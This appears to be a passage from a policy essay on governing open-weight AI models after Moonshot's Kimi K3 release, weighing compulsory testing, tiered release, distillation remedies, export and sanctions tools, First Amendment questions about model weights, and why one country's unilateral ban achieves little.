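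Amodei disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried most about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that if hackers and defenders receive the same model on the same day, hackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching, so defenders need a better model first.

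The letter is therefore more convincing on hacking than on biology, but even in hacking, defenders benefit from a head start. A developer could give vetted security teams hosted access for a few months before publishing the weights. Moonshot allowed only eleven days for Kimi K3.

### Testing every capable model

Compulsory testing had support from people who otherwise disagreed. Just Security's article against a ban proposed requiring any capable model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the American market. Under this proposal, the government could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a fault. A similar reply to the industry letter, published in Tech Policy Press, agreed that banning open models was a terrible idea but said there was no reason to exempt them from rules on reducing risk.

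There were several proposals for who should run the tests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a government-supervised industry body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. The proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors.

A hosted model could pass the test while an equally capable open-weight model fails it, because only a host can screen requests and close accounts. Supporters of open models could reasonably call the test a ban on the most capable open models.

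But the difference in results would reflect a real difference in risk. A regulator should admit this consequence and apply the test to few models. Amodei noted that some industry proposals would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. That exemption matters because a million-dollar test is a minor expense for Google but might stop a university from publishing anything.

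In July, the United States also lacked detailed safety standards to test models against. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends developing voluntary standards first and then writing them into purchasing contracts and binding rules. It estimates that $60 million a year would let CAISI run regular evaluations, including of Chinese models. Results also need to come out quickly. The paper's author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but that the Commerce Department then held the results for months.

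### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations, propose tiers of release instead of a simple choice between open and closed. A model's assessed risk and demonstrated safety would determine how openly its developer may share it. A developer might publish a low-risk model immediately, offer a riskier one to approved researchers, and keep a dangerous one on its own servers. This would give researchers some access to models that would otherwise stay closed.

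The middle tier is difficult to run. If a hundred laboratories receive the files, a thief needs to break into only one of them, so the developer may prefer to let researchers work on its own machines. Someone also has to decide who counts as a researcher, and a small university in Kenya will probably wait longer for approval than Stanford. A cautious developer may also lose users to a competitor that skips the tiers. The Centre sells no models and so has no obvious commercial stake in the result, but its proposal would need either a law or unusual restraint from companies that have such a stake.

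### Who benefits from the rules

Almost everyone in the dispute had money at stake.

| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No ban; chip controls, action on distillation and compulsory tests | Sells hosted models and would gain if rivals could not copy them |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter; wants a national framework | Sells hosted models and publishes some weights |
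| Nvidia | Against restrictions | Sells chips to people who run open models |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Google | Signed the letter | Rent out machines to run open models, and also sell access to closed ones |
| Meta and Mistral | Signed the letter | Publish weights to attract developers |
| DoorDash | Signed the letter | Uses Kimi for some internal tasks |
| Moonshot | Denies distillation | Can charge large hosts for using K3 |
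| Business Software Alliance | Wants to preserve access | Its members sell products that use open models |

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that the company had ever sought such a ban.

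Anthropic's proposals provide some evidence both for and against the view that it is acting out of self-interest. Chip controls and action on distillation would mainly burden its Chinese rivals, but compulsory tests would apply to its own models. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a milder version. Still, a rich company may support a strict rule because smaller rivals will find it harder to follow.

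These interests suggest that a legislature should not let either side write the threshold, though they don't show which side is right about the danger. An agency with its own testers could set the threshold, publish its reasons and exempt models that pose little risk.

Another objection to open weights concerns investment rather than safety. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier AI. The International Center for Law & Economics answered that he misunderstood how markets create value. Even if Ball is right, people who think frontier AI is advancing too fast might welcome the effect.

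### What to do about distillation

The White House and the letter's signatories distinguished ordinary distillation from theft. Companies routinely train small models on the answers of larger ones they own or have permission to use. Officials objected to companies that used fraudulent accounts or evaded access controls to collect answers in bulk from a rival's model.

Even without a new law, a laboratory can make it harder for users to extract its model's reasoning. According to Zhou, Anthropic did this in October by introducing a feature that stops users from modifying the conversation history. A laboratory can also close accounts and sue for breach of contract, though it may be hard to collect damages from a company in China.

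Just Security's article argues that national security powers are the wrong tool for protecting a company's intellectual property. It recommends a complaint to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing products from the American market. However, in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's authority covers material things, not digital files sent electronically. Congress would probably have to change the law before the commission could act against downloads of model weights.

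Any remedy for distillation should depend on how a company obtained the other model's answers. Distillation matters for safety because it can help a less advanced developer catch up sooner, but that is true whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Axios reported fears that a broad rule against distillation would also restrict independently built models.

### Seven instruments compared

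The table covers the main options for the American government. Several could be combined.

| Instrument | Risk it reduces | Does it reach foreign weights? | Main cost | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing | Misuse of dangerous domestic models | No | Less research and competition; users move to foreign models | Doubtful, especially if broad |
| Ban on hosting or business use | Faulty or biased models in products; dependence on a foreign supplier | Yes, within the country | Higher AI bills and less choice | Plausible for specific companies or uses |
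| Sanctions or Entity List | A foreign developer's access to money and technology | Mostly future models | Retaliation, and legal uncertainty for users | Existing powers apply, with limits |
| Export controls | Foreign use of domestic weights; chip controls slow foreign training | Chip controls affect future models only | Identity checks end open access to controlled weights | Possible, but published technology is generally exempt |
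| Licence to release | Catastrophic misuse | Only through conditions on market access | Delay and the risk of political favouritism | Needs a new law with safeguards for speech |
| Compulsory tests | Release of a model whose dangers nobody has measured | Yes, since officials can download and test them | Time and money, especially for small developers | More likely to survive than a ban |
| Public funding of safer open models | Dependence and poor default safeguards | Only by giving users an alternative | Taxpayers' money | Yes |

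A ban on openly releasing American models would burden American developers more than any other option and would probably achieve the least. An article in Just Security argues that it would shift the use of open models towards Chinese ones without slowing Chinese progress. Governments and universities that cannot afford to train a large model would still want one they could adapt.

A ban on hosting Chinese models would affect a model as big as K3 more than a smaller one, because few companies can run K3 without renting machines. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* identifies a Commerce Department power over foreign information technology and gives two precedents. In 2024 the department banned software from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to cooperate with intelligence services. In 2025 it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.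 The department could similarly target a particular AI developer, or keep a class of models out of power stations and defence systems.

Such a rule could reduce hidden faults and political bias in American products, but it would not stop a foreign criminal from renting machines elsewhere. A July commentary, *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), adds that a complete ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage and damage safety talks with Beijing. A narrow rule for critical systems would avoid most of these problems.

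The Entity List is less suitable for restricting the use of Chinese models than many officials seemed to think. It controls exports to listed companies, and an American who downloads a Chinese model is receiving something rather than exporting it. Z.ai was already on the list when Hugging Face, an American company, ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own machines. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to buy American chips and software, but would not by itself make every copy of its K3 model unlawful.

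Financial sanctions would go further, since they could prohibit Americans from doing business with Moonshot. That could block the separate agreement that K3's licence requires from hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue. It is less clear whether sanctions could stop people from downloading free files. The main American sanctions law, which also underlies the Commerce Department's power over foreign technology, exempts "informational materials", and it is unsettled whether model weights qualify. A federal judge relied on that exemption in 2020 to block the first attempt to ban TikTok.

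As another article in Just Security explains, export controls on American weights would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a controlled model, which would end open access to it. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

Public funding is the least restrictive option. It could pay for the slow work that makes an open model safer, such as filtering training data, hiring outsiders to test the model by attacking it, and maintaining corrected versions. Espinel asks governments to fund shared evaluation tools and datasets for defenders. Funding could lead a hospital to choose the safer model, particularly if that model is also cheap and good, but it won't lead criminals to do so. The government should attach safety conditions to the money, because some of the companies asking for it would publish open models anyway.

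### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment makes it hard for American governments to stop people from publishing. Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, an order or licensing system that prevents speech before it happens. If publishing weights counts as speech, a law requiring official permission to publish them could be challenged as a prior restraint, even if officials refused very few requests.

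In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights differ from source code because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. A person who reads a file of weights sees billions of numbers and learns almost nothing from them.

An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view. It describes language models as models of expressive activity that themselves have a strong claim to be "pure speech". On that view, courts would apply strict scrutiny, so the government would need a compelling reason for a restriction and could restrict no more than necessary. Another Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, takes a middle position. It argues that safety laws can be constitutional, but does not claim that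 weights lack all First Amendment protection.

Rozenshtein has the better account of what weight files do, but a government relying on it might still lose in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes building speech protections into any licensing system because nobody can be sure how the courts will rule.

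Those protections could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly, carry the burden of proof and obtain a prompt court decision. Under a similar licence for AI models, the agency might have 30 days to test a model and would then have to go to a judge if it wanted to block release, with classified evidence if necessary. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could publish the model.

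The Chinese developer Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in China, but its American users may have a right to receive what it publishes. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask for foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. In January 2025, however, the Court upheld a law against TikTok's Chinese ownership, mainly because the app collected Americans' data. That reasoning would not easily apply to a model that runs on an American company's own machines and sends nothing to China.

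Requiring a developer to test a model and publish the results would interfere less with speech than a ban, though the developer might still object to what it had to disclose. The government could also test public weights itself without needing permission. Its power to block release should be limited to models whose tests reveal a severe danger, because courts are more likely to accept a narrow power and most open models do not need to be blocked.

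### Why one country's restriction achieves little

An attacker can use any open-weight model on the internet, so the danger from open weights depends mainly on the most capable one published. Suppose the best open models from countries A, B and C are three, six and nine months behind the closed frontier.

| Who stops publishing | Best open model still available | Extra time for defenders |
|---|---|---|
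| Nobody | Three months behind | None |
| B only | Three months behind | None |
| A only | Six months behind | Three months |
| A and B | Nine months behind | Six months |

Country B would bear all the drawbacks of its ban and gain nothing. Country A would gain three months, which it could use to repair software or stockpile vaccines, but it would lose users to its rivals. Countries therefore have good reason to wait for each other. The example assumes that the models have similar safeguards and cost about the same to run. If B's model were much cheaper for attackers to run, a ban there would help more.

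Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the United States is closer to country B than to country A. This is a reason for the US government to avoid a unilateral ban, but American developers should still withhold a model that would let people do more in a dangerous field than existing open-weight models allow.

China might stop releasing open-weight models for its own reasons. Webster suggests that a cyberattack on Chinese interests could turn officials against open release. Chinese companies might also release less as they catch up, because giving a model away can win customers for a company that is behind but would hand a leading company's advantage to its competitors. K3's licence already calls for large hosts to negotiate, and the House committees report that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support. Beijing could also keep its best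 models in China in retaliation for American sanctions.

If China restricted open release, its reason for doing so would affect what other countries gained. If it withheld only models with dangerous biological or hacking abilities, everyone would be safer and most open models would remain available. If it withheld its best models to earn more from hosted access, foreign customers would lose independence, and the safety benefit would be accidental.

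Amodei thinks Beijing might cooperate on a limited goal such as preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, because such weapons threaten China too. The US and China could begin by agreeing on a few tests and a level of danger at which neither would allow a model to be published. They would not need to settle their dispute about distillation first or share the details of their models. Each could check the other's public releases by downloading them, but this would not reveal secret military models.

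If China stopped publishing its strongest models, the strongest new open-weight models would come mainly from American and European developers. A US or EU restriction on open release would then have much more effect on what attackers could download, and governments that had rightly rejected one in 2026 would need to reconsider.
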